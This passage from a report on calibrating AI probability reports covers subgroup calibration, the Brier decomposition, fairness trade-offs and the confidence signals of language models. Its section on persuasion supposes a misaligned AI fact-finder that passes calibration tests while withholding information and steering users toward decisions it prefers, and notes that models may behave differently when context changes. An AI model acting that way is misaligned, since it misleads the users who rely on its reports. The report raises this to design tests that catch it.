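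Fedorova and colleagues added groups based on the model's reasoning. They tested Qwen3-8B, a small openly available model, on two sets of multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU and MMLU-Pro) and two sets of short-answer trivia (TriviaQA and PopQA). After each answer, they asked the model whether the answer was correct and used the probability of "True" relative to "False" as the initial confidence. Another model, Gemma4-31B, read only the reasoning and answered ten questions about it, such as whether it expressed uncertainty, corrected an earlier claim or checked a step independently. Each of these ten questions defined a group. The researchers fitted the corrections on one set of questions and measured Brier scores on others.

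| Correction | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| Overall only | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| By topic | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| By topic and reasoning | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

Adding the reasoning groups lowered the Brier score by 4.5–15.0% compared with correcting by topic alone. Calibration within topics stayed about the same, so the score improved mainly because the reported probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better. Correcting by topic helped the worst topics most. On PopQA, the overall correction left one topic with an average squared error of 0.436, a typical gap of 66 points. Correcting by topic reduced the worst topic's error to 0.090, or about 30 points, which is still far too large to take that topic's probabilities at face value.

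The method requires features of the written reasoning to correlate with errors in the model's confidence, but the reasoning doesn't have to be a faithful account of how the model reached its answer. The method also needs labelled examples that resemble the questions users will ask.

### Differences between languages

Calibration is worth checking by language, because a developer may test a model in English and sell it worldwide. *Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured calibration for eight families of small and medium-sized open models. On exam questions in 15 languages, LLaMA3 had an ECE of 4.6% in English and an average of 23.1% in the other languages, where it was mostly underconfident. Aya, a model built for many languages, was overconfident in all of them, including English.

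The gap between English and other languages varied by model. Qwen3, which was trained on 119 languages, had an ECE of 12.1% in English and 13.7% in other languages. Olmo3 was poorly calibrated in both, and slightly worse in English. Good calibration in English is therefore weak evidence of good calibration in other languages, and the size of the difference has to be measured for each model.

Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, compared English with 16 African languages to test whether the language itself makes calibration worse. Across seven models, the expected calibration error (ECE) on translated exam questions was 0.19 higher in the African languages than in English, but the models also answered about half as many questions correctly. When Grimbly kept only the hardest English questions, so that accuracy was the same in both groups, ECE was 0.09 lower in the African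 languages. The models had answered many of the hard English questions confidently but wrongly.

Some of the apparent effect of language may therefore come from question difficulty. Grimbly could not separate the two completely, because the models did worse in the African languages even on questions that were equally hard in English. But someone who asks a question in Swahili usually doesn't know how hard it is for the model, so the calibration figure for Swahili is the one she can use.

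Correcting the models' probabilities separately for each language reduced the average ECE in the African languages from 0.43 to about 0.05, but the corrected probabilities were no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. To keep its error rate as low as in English, a model could answer only about 7.6% of the African-language questions, and the correction barely changed that share.

### Which groups should a standard name?

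One reason to name a group is that errors in it do the most harm. Fedorova and colleagues call such groups "externally important" and give the example of medicine, where calibration is required even if the questions are not unusually error-prone. They call a group "internally important" if it reveals errors that the existing list misses. For example, nobody needs a guarantee for answers whose reasoning wavered, but including them as a group can make all the reports more accurate.

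Calibration also matters within groups defined by what the user knows. The guarantee in the previous section assumed that the user knows nothing relevant beyond the report, but an inspector who can see that a bridge is old and coastal knows more than that. If the reports are also calibrated among old coastal bridges, the guarantee holds again, because she can sort the cases by both report and type and the same proof applies. The same is true of anything else she takes into account, including her own confidence in the claim.

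A standard should therefore name the groups where errors do the most harm and the groups that users will recognise and act on, and limit the error in each. Developers can themselves look for groups that help predict errors, since a lower Brier score will show when they have found useful ones.

The list has to include the combinations that matter. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* describes an algorithm that gives everyone the same score, meant to represent an 80% chance of some outcome. The score is right for Black people and white people, for 20-year-olds and 35-year-olds, and for each combination of race and age. But the outcome occurs for 92.5% of the men and 67.5% of the women. For Emily, a white woman of 20, the outcome rate in her group is 80% if she is classified by race or age, 67.5% if by sex, and 70% if by all three.

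### The right group for a single case

Dividing the cases by every relevant detail quickly leaves too few in each group to check calibration. Ten yes-or-no details make 1,024 combinations, and splitting each by ten levels of confidence gives 10,240 cells. Fedorova and colleagues had 4,126 MMLU questions in their test set, fewer than one for every two cells. With enough data, this division would work, because a forecaster that is calibrated for every combination of known details gives the true probability conditional on those details.

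When a cell contains only a few cases, the observed share is mostly due to chance, and correcting the report to match it can make later forecasts worse. Detommaso and colleagues reduce this problem by correcting larger sets, such as all the cases in a group with a report of at most p. Manggala and colleagues first fit a smooth correction and then sort the results into bins, which helps when some groups have little data. The section on testing covers how many outcomes each group needs.

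Philosophers have proposed a similar compromise for the reference class problem: use the narrowest class with reliable statistics. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* reports that Alan Hájek, author of an influential paper on the problem, considers the prospects for such rules "dim". A narrower class may have too few cases, and two classes of similar size may give different answers when neither contains the other. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* explains that, for Hájek, probabilities are always conditional on some description of the event. On that view, Emily has one probability given her age and another given her sex, but none that is independent of how she is described.

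*A Unifying Perspective* points out that a user can choose a forecasting method that is calibrated on the sets she cares about, but Emily still has to work out which set she should care about.

*Does calibration mean what they say it means* also argues that only a perfect forecaster could be calibrated in every group. For any other forecaster, one can define a group of only the people it gets wrong. This argument doesn't undermine a calibration standard for decisions, because nobody can tell who belongs to such a group until the outcomes are known. Emily's sex is different because a decision maker can know it beforehand.

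### When calibrated models disagree

Two calibrated models can disagree about the same bridge. For the 400 bridges, suppose model A uses only location and gives 40% for coastal bridges and 20% for inland ones, while model B uses only age and gives 50% for old bridges and 10% for new ones. Both are perfectly calibrated on average, but for an old inland bridge, A gives 20% and B gives 50%. A council with a closure threshold of 25% would leave that bridge open if it used A and close it if it used B.

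Multicalibration reduces such disagreements without ruling them out. Roth and colleagues note that models can be consistent with the data on a large list of groups and still disagree about many individuals. The reconciliation procedure described earlier needs a large group for which the models' average forecasts differ, and counting shows that there always is one. Suppose two models differ by at least ten points on 20% of all cases. In at least half of these cases, the same model gives the higher forecast. Those cases make up at least 10% of the total, and the models' average forecasts for them differ by at least ten points.

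Models A and B differ by 30 points on old inland bridges. The observed share of dangerous bridges in this group is 40%, so both models are wrong and should now report 40%. They also differ by 30 points on new coastal bridges, where both should report 20%. After these corrections, they differ by only ten points on the remaining bridges. If their developers consider this close enough, the procedure stops, even though A reports 40% and B reports 50% for old coastal bridges, 60% of which are dangerous.

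Rival models with equal accuracy often arise because developers search only among models of one form, such as decision trees of limited depth. Reconciliation can improve on both models because it can produce one outside that form.

A few disputed cases may remain. Roth and colleagues imagine a man called Kasey who belongs to the 1% of people about whom two reconciled models still disagree. Few people are in his position, so an institution can refer them to a panel of experts or use whichever forecast is more favourable to them. A bridge board could likewise send an engineer to each bridge its models disagree about.

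### Calibration and equal error rates

When the cases are people, some people also consider calibration within groups a requirement of fairness. This requirement became controversial because of COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will be arrested again. ProPublica, a news organisation, found in 2016 that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk more often than it did white defendants. Others replied that its scores were equally well calibrated for both groups.

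Both findings can be true at once, as an invented example with two groups of 100 people shows. The scores are calibrated within each group, and a court treats anyone with a score above 50% as high-risk.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Scored 80% (rearrested) | 50 (40) | 20 (16) |
| Scored 20% (rearrested) | 50 (10) | 80 (16) |
| Base rate | 50% | 32% |
| High-risk label among those not rearrested | 10 of 50, or 20% | 4 of 68, or 6% |
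| Low-risk label among those rearrested | 10 of 50, or 20% | 16 of 32, or 50% |

A score of 80% means an 80% chance of rearrest in both groups. But among people who would not be rearrested, those in group A are more than three times as likely as those in group B to get the high-risk label.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove that this kind of conflict is almost unavoidable. They consider three conditions: calibration within each group, equal average scores across the two groups for people who are rearrested, and equal average scores across the groups for people who are not. All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. They can hold approximately only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

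A short proof uses a relationship that Pleiss and colleagues describe in *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017). Let b be a group's base rate, s₁ the average score of those who are rearrested and s₀ the average score of those who are not. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to b, so

b·s₁ + (1 − b)·s₀ = b, and therefore s₀ / (1 − s₁) = b / (1 − b).

If two groups have the same s₀ and s₁, the left side is the same for both, so their base rates must be equal. The only exception is perfect prediction, where s₁ = 1 and s₀ = 0. In the example, group A has an s₁ of 0.68 and an s₀ of 0.32, while group B has an s₁ of 0.50 and an s₀ of about 0.24.

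Kleinberg and colleagues don't recommend one condition over the others, but they give a reason to want calibration. If the same score means different risks in two groups, a decision maker has an incentive to treat people with that score differently by group. Robert Long argues in *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) against using equal false-positive rates to measure fairness. He also notes that in criminal justice the base rates of men and women differ far more than those of any racial groups, so the conflict isn't limited to race.

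The theorem applies to scores, not to the decisions people base on them, so some compromise is possible. Reich and Vijaykumar (2020), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, show that calibrated scores can sometimes lead to decisions with equal error rates at a single threshold. The data must be informative enough, and the decisions are generally less accurate than the best available. They applied their method to COMPAS and removed the difference in error rates while keeping the scores calibrated. But the scores were designed for one threshold, and a user who weighs the errors differently, and so needs another threshold, might not get equal error rates.

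Another way is to keep the most accurate calibrated scores and use a different threshold for each group. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example with base rates of 50% and 30%. Lowering the second group's threshold to 30% raises its false-positive rate to 26.9%, the same as the first group's. This equalizes the rates by wrongly labelling more people in the second group high-risk, and people with the same probability may now be treated differently.

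It makes sense to require an AI fact-finder's reports to be calibrated within each group, and to leave any requirement about error rates to the people who make the decisions. Error rates depend on the decision threshold as well as the AI's scores. If the court in the example lowered its threshold to 10%, it would label everyone high-risk, and the two groups would have equal error rates without any change to the AI.

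Calibration within groups is not enough for fairness. Suppose the scores in the table were probabilities of repaying a loan, and a bank lent to anyone above 50%. If the AI reported 32% for everyone in group B, it would be perfectly calibrated within that group, but the bank would turn away the 20 people whose chance of repaying was 80%.

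## Can a calibrated source still be uninformative or misleading?

A forecaster who gives every case the base rate is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell cases apart, like the AI that gave every loan applicant in group B a 32% chance of repaying. Philip Dawid made this point in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) with the example of a forecaster who always reports the long-run frequency of rain. Some language models similarly give nearly all their answers the same confidence level, as a later section describes.

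Foster and Hart (2022) imagine a place where it rains every other day in *Calibeating*. A forecaster who said 50% every day would be calibrated, but one who said 75% before each rainy day and 25% before each dry one would be far more useful, despite being miscalibrated. Anyone who had seen a few weeks of the record could read 75% as rain and 25% as no rain.

Foster and Hart explain this by separating two of a forecaster's tasks, sorting days into groups and then giving each group a probability. Calibration concerns only the probabilities. The forecaster can correct a group's probability using only past outcomes, but changing it can't separate the wet days from the dry ones within that group.

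### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score depends on both the sorting and the labels, and in 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to separate their effects. Suppose a fraction w of the cases get the report p, and the claim is true in a share o of them. Let b be the base rate over all cases. Then

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty,

where, summing over all the reported values,

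- reliability = Σ w(p − o)²
- resolution = Σ w(o − b)²
- uncertainty = b(1 − b).

Reliability measures calibration error, so a low value is good despite the name. Resolution measures how far the observed share in each group is from the base rate, and a high value is good. Uncertainty depends only on the claims and equals the score of a forecaster who always reports the base rate.

The proof starts within a group, where the mean squared difference between report and outcome is (p − o)² + o(1 − o), the squared error of the label plus the variance of the outcomes. The average variance within groups equals the total variance, b(1 − b), minus the variance between groups, which is the resolution. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) shows that every strictly proper score splits into three terms of this kind.

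For the 1,000 bridges in the first section, reliability is 0.0065, resolution is 0.0268 and uncertainty is 0.1289, which gives the Brier score of 0.109. Correcting all the labels would lower the score only to 0.102. The AI could lower it further only by sorting the bridges better.

*Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) suggests that a useful forecast should at least have a lower Brier score than constantly forecasting the base rate would, which means that its resolution must exceed its reliability term. The bridge reports easily meet this standard, but the board lost money by trusting them.

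### A good score with a bad decision

Suppose half the bridges in a set have a dangerous defect, and three forecasters assess them. The first always reports 50%. The second divides the bridges into two equal groups and reports 90% for one and 10% for the other, which are the true shares of defective bridges in each. The third is overconfident and reports 99% and 1% for the same groups. The last two columns show the average cost per bridge for the board, whose threshold is 5%, and for the footbridge council, whose threshold is 20%. The council loses 4 units if it misses a defect.

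| Reports | True shares | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score | Board's cost | Council's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 90%, 10% | 90%, 10% | 0 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 99%, 1% | 90%, 10% | 0.0081 | 0.16 | 0.098 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

The overconfident forecaster's Brier score is far better than the constant forecaster's and nearly as good as the calibrated forecaster's. But a board that trusts the overconfident forecaster leaves open every bridge reported at 1%, and a tenth of those bridges are dangerous. Its costs are twice what they would be if it had used the constant forecaster, who knows nothing about individual bridges. A good Brier score therefore doesn't show that a board can take the numbers at face value.

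The calibrated 90% and 10% reports don't help the board either. Both figures are above 5%, so the board closes every bridge, just as it would if it knew only the base rate. The council, however, halves its costs. Whether a source is informative enough depends on the decision, while resolution is only an average over all the distinctions the source makes.

Even the worst possible reports can have high resolution. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) points out that a forecaster who reports 0% for every true claim and 100% for every false one has the highest resolution possible. The reliability term and the Brier score are then both 1. Someone who knew to reverse these reports could identify every true claim, but anyone who took them at face value would be certain and wrong each time.

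### Sharpness and resolution

Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, propose that forecasters should maximize sharpness subject to calibration. Sharpness is how concentrated the forecasts are, which for a yes-or-no claim means how close they are to 0 or 1. It depends only on the forecasts, so unlike calibration and resolution, it can be measured before the outcomes are known.

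One measure of sharpness is the variance of the reports. For calibrated reports, it equals the resolution because each report p equals the observed share o. The 90% and 10% reports score 0.16 on both. The 99% and 1% reports have a sharpness of 0.24, but their resolution is still 0.16 because the forecaster has learned nothing more about the bridges. Someone who tossed a coin to choose between 99% and 1% would also have a sharpness of 0.24, but a resolution of zero and a Brier score of 0.49, almost twice as bad as the constant forecaster's.

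Sharpness is therefore good only in calibrated forecasts, and confident-sounding reports are not evidence of knowledge. "Sharpness" also has an older meaning, which can cause confusion. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification* (2026), following the meteorologist Sanders, uses it to mean the average variance of outcomes within groups, where lower is better. Foster and Hart call that quantity the refinement score.

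In *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle*, Pohle (2020) notes that Gneiting and colleagues' rule applies only to perfectly calibrated forecasts, which are rare in practice. He proposes aiming for both high resolution and low miscalibration instead, and argues that forecasters may often have to sacrifice some of one to improve the other. He also proves that a forecast containing more information has higher resolution.

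Pohle applied the decomposition to forecasts of inflation and economic growth from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters. He found no sign of miscalibration, but next-quarter forecasts were far less accurate than current-quarter forecasts because they had much less resolution. They still clearly beat a standard statistical model, which suggests that the task was hard. Low resolution doesn't prove that a forecaster is careless or hiding something, so a standard has to allow for the difficulty of the questions.

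### Passing a calibration test without knowing anything

A forecaster who always gives the base rate has to know what it is. Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that someone who knows nothing about the weather, not even the base rate, can produce forecasts that are calibrated in the long run, whatever the weather turns out to be. Hart (2022) reports in *Calibrated Forecasts* that many journals rejected the paper without review because the result "cannot be true", and that it took seven years to appear.

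The forecaster has to randomize her forecasts. Suppose she follows a fixed rule instead, and an opponent who knows the rule controls the weather. The opponent makes it rain whenever she is about to report less than 50% and keeps it dry otherwise, so she is always wrong by at least 50 points. If she picks her forecast at random, the opponent can't know in advance which figure she will give.

In one simple method, the forecaster keeps a tally for each probability she uses. The tally is the number of rainy days among the days she gave that probability, minus the number she predicted. Suppose she has said 40% on ten days and five were rainy, so the tally for 40% is +1. She has also said 50% on ten days and four were rainy, so the tally for 50% is −1. Today she tosses a coin to choose between 40% and 50%.

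| Today's weather | If she says 40% | If she says 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | Tally moves 0.6 away from zero | Tally moves 0.5 towards zero |
| No rain | Tally moves 0.4 towards zero | Tally moves 0.5 away from zero |

The two possible changes nearly cancel on average, whatever the weather. If the tallies are unequal in size, the forecaster adjusts the odds of the coin. She can always continue in this way because the tally for 0% can never be negative and the tally for 100% can never be positive, so there is always either a figure with a tally of zero or a neighbouring pair, like 40% and 50%, whose tallies have opposite signs.

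Hart's own proof treats forecasting as a game between a forecaster and a "rainmaker". A forecaster who knew the rainmaker's strategy could report the true chance of rain each day, rounded to the nearest available figure, and the law of large numbers would keep her calibrated. Since she has a good reply to every strategy, and the game is finite and lets players randomize, von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that a single forecasting strategy works against all of them. Hart also shows that an expected calibration error of at most 1/N needs no more than N³ days, so 1,000 days are enough for an error of ten percentage points and a million for an error of one point.

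*Calibeating Made Simple* (2026) concludes that calibration alone cannot distinguish expertise from uninformative procedures. In *A nonmanipulable test*, Olszewski and Sandroni (2009) describe what this means for someone hiring an expert. Alice offers Bob a reward for his forecasts and a larger penalty if they fail her test, hoping that only a real expert will accept. But if she uses a calibration test, Bob can accept even if he knows nothing, because he is almost certain to pass.

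Stricter versions of the test have the same weakness. Olszewski and Sandroni list proofs that Bob can also pass tests that check calibration on many subsequences, and any other test that uses only his actual forecasts and the outcomes, as long as the test is unlikely to reject a true expert. They construct a test he can't be sure of passing, but it requires him to state in advance what he would forecast after every possible history. Even then, for any finite list of processes that might generate the data, he can make rejection very unlikely under all of them. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013) avoids the problem by restricting the processes to those in which the order of the outcomes carries no information. A test based on forecasts and outcomes alone can then accept correct forecasts without being open to manipulation.

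The theorem only partly undermines calibration tests of language models, because the bookkeeping method requires the forecaster to learn each outcome before making later forecasts. A model that answers a fixed list of questions without feedback can't use this method, although it could still report the base rate if it knew it. Calibration still has some value to users, because the guarantee of no regret holds whoever produced the forecasts. If the forecaster is ignorant, though, the guarantee means only that a user does no worse than if she had taken the best single action every time. The computer scientist Jessica Hullman, writing on a statistics blog, warns against confusing good individual decisions with calibration achieved through "clever posthoc error accounting".

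Foster and Hart recommend testing expertise with the Brier score, which nobody can lower without information. If each day's weather is an independent coin toss, no forecaster can score below 0.25 in the long run. But suppose rain usually lasts exactly two days, so that the day after a first wet day is wet 90% of the time, and the day after two wet days is dry 90% of the time. A forecaster who notices this can put each kind of day in its own group, where the variance is only 0.09.

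They also show how to add calibration to an informative source. The user replaces each forecast with the share of rainy days among earlier days with the same forecast. In the long run, this lowers the Brier score by at least the source's calibration error, even if the weather is chosen to defeat the method. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) describes this as gaining calibration without sacrificing the source's "expertise". A user who will learn many outcomes should therefore prefer an informative but miscalibrated AI to a calibrated but uninformative one. Until she has those outcomes, she can't take the informative AI's numbers at face value.

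### A source that wants a particular decision

The uninformative source described so far lacked information, but a source that knows the truth and cares what the user does can choose which information to leave out. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible. Of every 100 defendants, 30 are guilty. The judge wants to be right as often as possible, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 50%.

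If the prosecutor reports nothing, the judge acquits everyone. If he reveals the truth, she convicts the 30 who are guilty. But he can get more convictions by designing an investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Half of the 60 incriminated defendants are guilty, so he truthfully reports a 50% probability of guilt for each of them and 0% for the other 40. Every report is calibrated, and the judge convicts 60 people, although she knows that only 30 are guilty.

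The judge convicts at a reported probability of 50% just as surely as at 100%, so the prosecutor needs no more evidence of guilt than that. He designs the investigation to give the same report for the guilty defendants and enough innocent ones to lower the probability to 50%. The judge gains nothing from the investigation. She decides 70 of 100 cases correctly, convicting 30 guilty defendants and acquitting 40 innocent ones, but she would also have been right in 70 cases if she had acquitted everyone without hearing any evidence. This happens even though she knows exactly how the prosecutor designed the investigation and that he designed it to get convictions.

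In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, a prosecutor must report his findings honestly, but he chooses whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to order. An AI fact-finder that chooses its own searches would have similar power. It could stop searching as soon as the probability was high enough to support the decision it preferred.

*Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2024) studies an expert who makes repeated forecasts and whom the user trusts only while the forecasts pass a calibration test. Jain and Perchet prove that the expert can pass while hiding some of what she knows, but not while exaggerating it. If the true chance of rain is 80% on some days and 20% on others, she can mix the two kinds of day and report 60% and 40%, but reports of 100% and 0% would fail. Formally, the possible distributions of calibrated forecasts are the mean-preserving contractions of the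 distribution of truthful ones. Within this limit, the expert can do as well as a prosecutor who commits to an investigation in advance, if the penalty for failing the test is high enough to deter cheating.

In one application, a financial platform earns money from the time users spend on it. The true chance that the market will be in its good state is always either 5% or 95%, but users would leave quickly if they saw such clear forecasts. Depending on how much the platform values engagement and reputation, its best calibrated strategy can be to report 15% or 85% instead. To keep these figures calibrated, it deliberately reports the wrong one a ninth of the time. On days when it reports 85%, the true chance is 95% eight ninths of the time and 5% one ninth of the time, which averages 85%.

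### How much a tolerance for error adds

Real standards have to tolerate some calibration error. In *Persuasive Calibration*, Feng and Tang (2025) study how a company could exploit that tolerance when its interests differ from those of the people using its predictive model. They limit the model's expected calibration error (ECE) and assume that users take its predictions at face value. If the company's payoff depends only on the prediction and the action it leads to, one optimal strategy is to make predictions too high at the top of the scale, too low at the bottom and exactly calibrated in between. Some of these ranges may be empty.

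The prosecutor benefits most from the tolerance by reporting 50% for even more innocent defendants. With an ECE of 0.05, he can report 50% for 70 of every 100 defendants, of whom 30 (43%) are guilty. The calibration error is 0.7 × (0.50 − 0.43) = 0.05. Each additional 0.01 of permitted ECE gains him two convictions per 100 defendants, until everyone is convicted at an ECE of 0.20.

| Reports | Convictions per 100 | Judge is right | ECE | Brier score |
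|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% for everyone | 0 | 70 | 0 | 0.21 |
| The truth | 30 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% for 60, 0% for 40 | 60 | 70 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 50% for 70, 0% for 30 | 70 | 60 | 0.05 | 0.175 |
| 50% for everyone | 100 | 30 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

With an ECE of 0.05, the judge is right less often than she would be if she ignored the prosecutor, even though his reports have a better Brier score than always forecasting the base rate. A limit on average calibration error is risky when the source can choose where its errors occur, because it will put them at the user's decision threshold.

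But a stricter limit on error isn't always better for the user. Feng and Tang give an example in which the user gains when the permitted error rises within a certain range, because the source then has an incentive to provide better information. They also observe that ordinary neural networks are often overconfident at both ends of the scale. That pattern in a reliability diagram is therefore not evidence that anyone is trying to manipulate the user.

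A source can manipulate its users without knowing the whole population. In *Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration*, the source learns from only a sample of past cases which predictions best serve its own aims while remaining decision calibrated for its users. The amount of data it needs doesn't depend on how many kinds of cases there are. With a single user, it does almost as well as a source that knows the whole distribution and chooses from the same set of predictors. In the paper's examples, which are benign, a government agency wants farmers to grow a variety of crops, and an electricity company wants households to save power when the grid is under stress.

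The users still have almost no swap regret, but swap regret only compares their decisions with others they could have made from the same reports. It doesn't measure how much better they could have decided if the source had reported everything it knew. For example, the judge has no swap regret even though she convicts 30 innocent people on the prosecutor's calibrated reports.

### Testing for informativeness

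An AI fact-finder may be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its users don't share. A calibration test limits how far such an AI can exaggerate but doesn't stop it from withholding information, so users need a separate test of how informative its reports are. Beating the base rate on the Brier score is too easy a standard for that test, because even the prosecutor's calibrated reports meet it, scoring 0.15 against the base rate's 0.21 (lower is better).

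A better test uses past cases with known outcomes to check whether acting on the AI's reports would have led to smaller total losses than taking the best single action in every case. The prosecutor's reports fail, because the judge is right 70 times with or without them. The calibrated 90% and 10% reports also fail for the bridge board, although they pass for the council. A standard for a general-purpose AI should therefore cover a range of decision thresholds, including the extreme ones that users with high stakes will have.

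A source that passes a calibration test may still give probabilities that leave out most of the information it has. Nobody knows the highest resolution possible for a set of claims, so the tester has to compare the AI with a rival, such as another model or a human expert with access to the same evidence. The AI's resolution should be at least as high as the rival's. The tester should also check whether the rival can separate true claims from false ones among those to which the AI gave the same probability.

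Suppose a court clerk finds solid alibis for 20 of the 60 defendants reported at 50%. None of the 20 is guilty, so the prosecutor's reports are not calibrated within the group of defendants with alibis. Of the other 40, 30 are guilty, so their probability should be 75%. If the judge uses both sources, she convicts 40 people instead of 60 and decides 90 of the 100 cases correctly. She can't tell from the alibis whether the prosecutor hid them or never looked for them, but she should use the combined figures either way. Requiring calibration within groups makes it harder for a source to withhold information, as long as someone other than the source can check the evidence that defines the groups.

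Users can also keep their thresholds secret. The prosecutor reports 50% because he knows that is enough for the judge to convict. If she had secretly required 60%, she would have convicted nobody on the same reports. A prosecutor who feared this might report 60% to be safe, and could then include only 20 innocent defendants with the 30 guilty ones. If the judge's threshold was in fact 50%, she would now be right 80 times instead of 70. Jeffrey wanted scientists to report probabilities because they can't know which decisions will depend on them. Not knowing this also makes it harder for a source with its own aims to mislead the user.

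Rewarding the AI for a good Brier score would encourage truthful reports only if the reward outweighed its stake in the decision. Jain and Perchet leave open which tests would make truthful forecasting the best strategy for an expert with a stake in the outcome. Comparing the AI with rivals also can't reveal information that only the AI has, a gap that becomes more serious as AIs come to have more information than any available rival. The tester can include claims she has verified or refuted by other means, but these are informative only if the AI treats them like the others, and some models behave differently when the context changes.

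## Which of the model's numbers counts as its probability?

A language model does not have one number that is its probability. Researchers can obtain at least five, and they can differ widely for the same answer. Take the question "Who was the third president of the United States?", and suppose a model answers "Thomas Jefferson", which is correct. (The percentages in this example are invented.)

### Five ways to get a number

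Models write text in small pieces called tokens and assign a probability to every possible next token. If the model gives "Thomas" 50% as the first word of its answer and "Jefferson" 98% after that, the token probability of the full answer is 0.50 × 0.98 = 49%. Longer answers have more probabilities to multiply, so they get lower figures. To compensate, researchers often use the geometric mean, which for these two tokens is √0.49 = 70%.

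Suppose the model also gives 35% to the one-word answer "Jefferson". It then gives the right man at least 84%, but his full name only 49%. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, describe how different wordings of one answer, such as "computer" and "PC", compete for probability. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) measures the probability lost to other wordings as the total for all the wordings minus the probability of the one scored, which is 35 points here. If other wordings take less probability than the gap between the two leading answers, the loss can't change which answer comes first. But a decision maker needs the answer's full probability, and the scored wording's probability is still too low.

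Conversely, a model can give a false sentence a high probability because each word follows naturally from the ones before. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows".

A second method asks the model to judge the answer. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, showed a model the question and its proposed answer, asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false, and read the token probability of "(A)", which they called P(True). The model no longer has to choose a wording for the answer, but the result still depends on the prompt. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Adding examples improved it, and on short-answer questions, so did listing several of the model's other attempts.

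The third signal is agreement among repeated samples. Suppose the model answers the question ten times and writes "Thomas Jefferson" five times, "Jefferson" three times and "James Monroe" twice. Counting exact matches gives 50%. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) groups answers by meaning, which here gives 80%. Agreement measures how consistently the model gives an answer, so a misconception that it repeats every time gets 100%.

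Researchers can also train a classifier on the model's activations, the internal values it computes while processing text. Kadavath and colleagues trained an extra output to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using the share of correct answers among 30 sampled answers as the target. This output gives a probability before the model writes an answer.

The last method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number. Stated confidence is easy to get but often coarse. Xiong and colleagues found that it was mostly between 80% and 100%, in multiples of five. In one test in Kumaran's *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), Gemma 4 gave a confidence of 100 for more than 98% of its answers.

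| Signal | In the example | What it measures | Available for closed models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 49%, or 70% per token | How likely the model is to write these exact words | Only if the provider releases it |
| P(True) | 88% | How likely the model is to label the answer true | Only if the provider releases it, though repeated sampling gives an estimate |
| Agreement | 80% | How often the model gives this answer | Yes, at the cost of repeated queries |
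| Activations | 75% | Whatever the classifier learned to predict | Only to the developer |
| Stated confidence | 95% | The number the model writes when asked | Yes |

The first row is harder to apply to models that reason at length before answering. Kumaran notes that their uncertainty is spread over the whole reasoning, so the probability of the final answer token captures little of it. Users also judge a model's confidence by its hedging and refusals. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that a model's token probabilities can be well calibrated when its stated confidence is not, or the reverse. They recommend that evaluators state which signal they are testing.

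### Early comparisons disagreed

Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that the token probabilities of large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. The model answered with a single letter, so an option's probability could not be split among different wordings. Calibration worsened when the researchers replaced one option with "none of the above".

A year later, *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) found that stated confidence was usually better calibrated than the probability of the answer for chatbots such as ChatGPT and GPT-4, which had gone through preference training (the subject of the next section). On trivia questions, ChatGPT's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.140 for the probability of its answer and 0.068 for its stated confidence. But most providers did not release token probabilities, so the researchers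 estimated them from ten samples per question, in effect comparing stated confidence with agreement among the samples.

Xiong and colleagues found that the models' stated confidence was much too high, and that agreement among samples helped to tell right answers from wrong ones. Methods that used the models' internal probabilities did only slightly better than those that used text alone, with an AUROC of 0.605 against 0.522, where 0.5 is chance. No method was consistently best. These studies used different models, questions and prompts, so they could not show which difference caused the conflict.

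### The same answer after different prompts

Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, removed most of those differences. They asked five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters questions from four datasets, requesting a best guess and the probability that it was correct. This gave 20 combinations of model and dataset, each with 734 to 1,155 answers. They then kept each answer, its stated confidence and its grade fixed, and measured the answer's token probability when different texts preceded it.

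| Text before the answer | Average token probability | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Question and "Answer:", both in the user's message | 14.9% | 0.568 |
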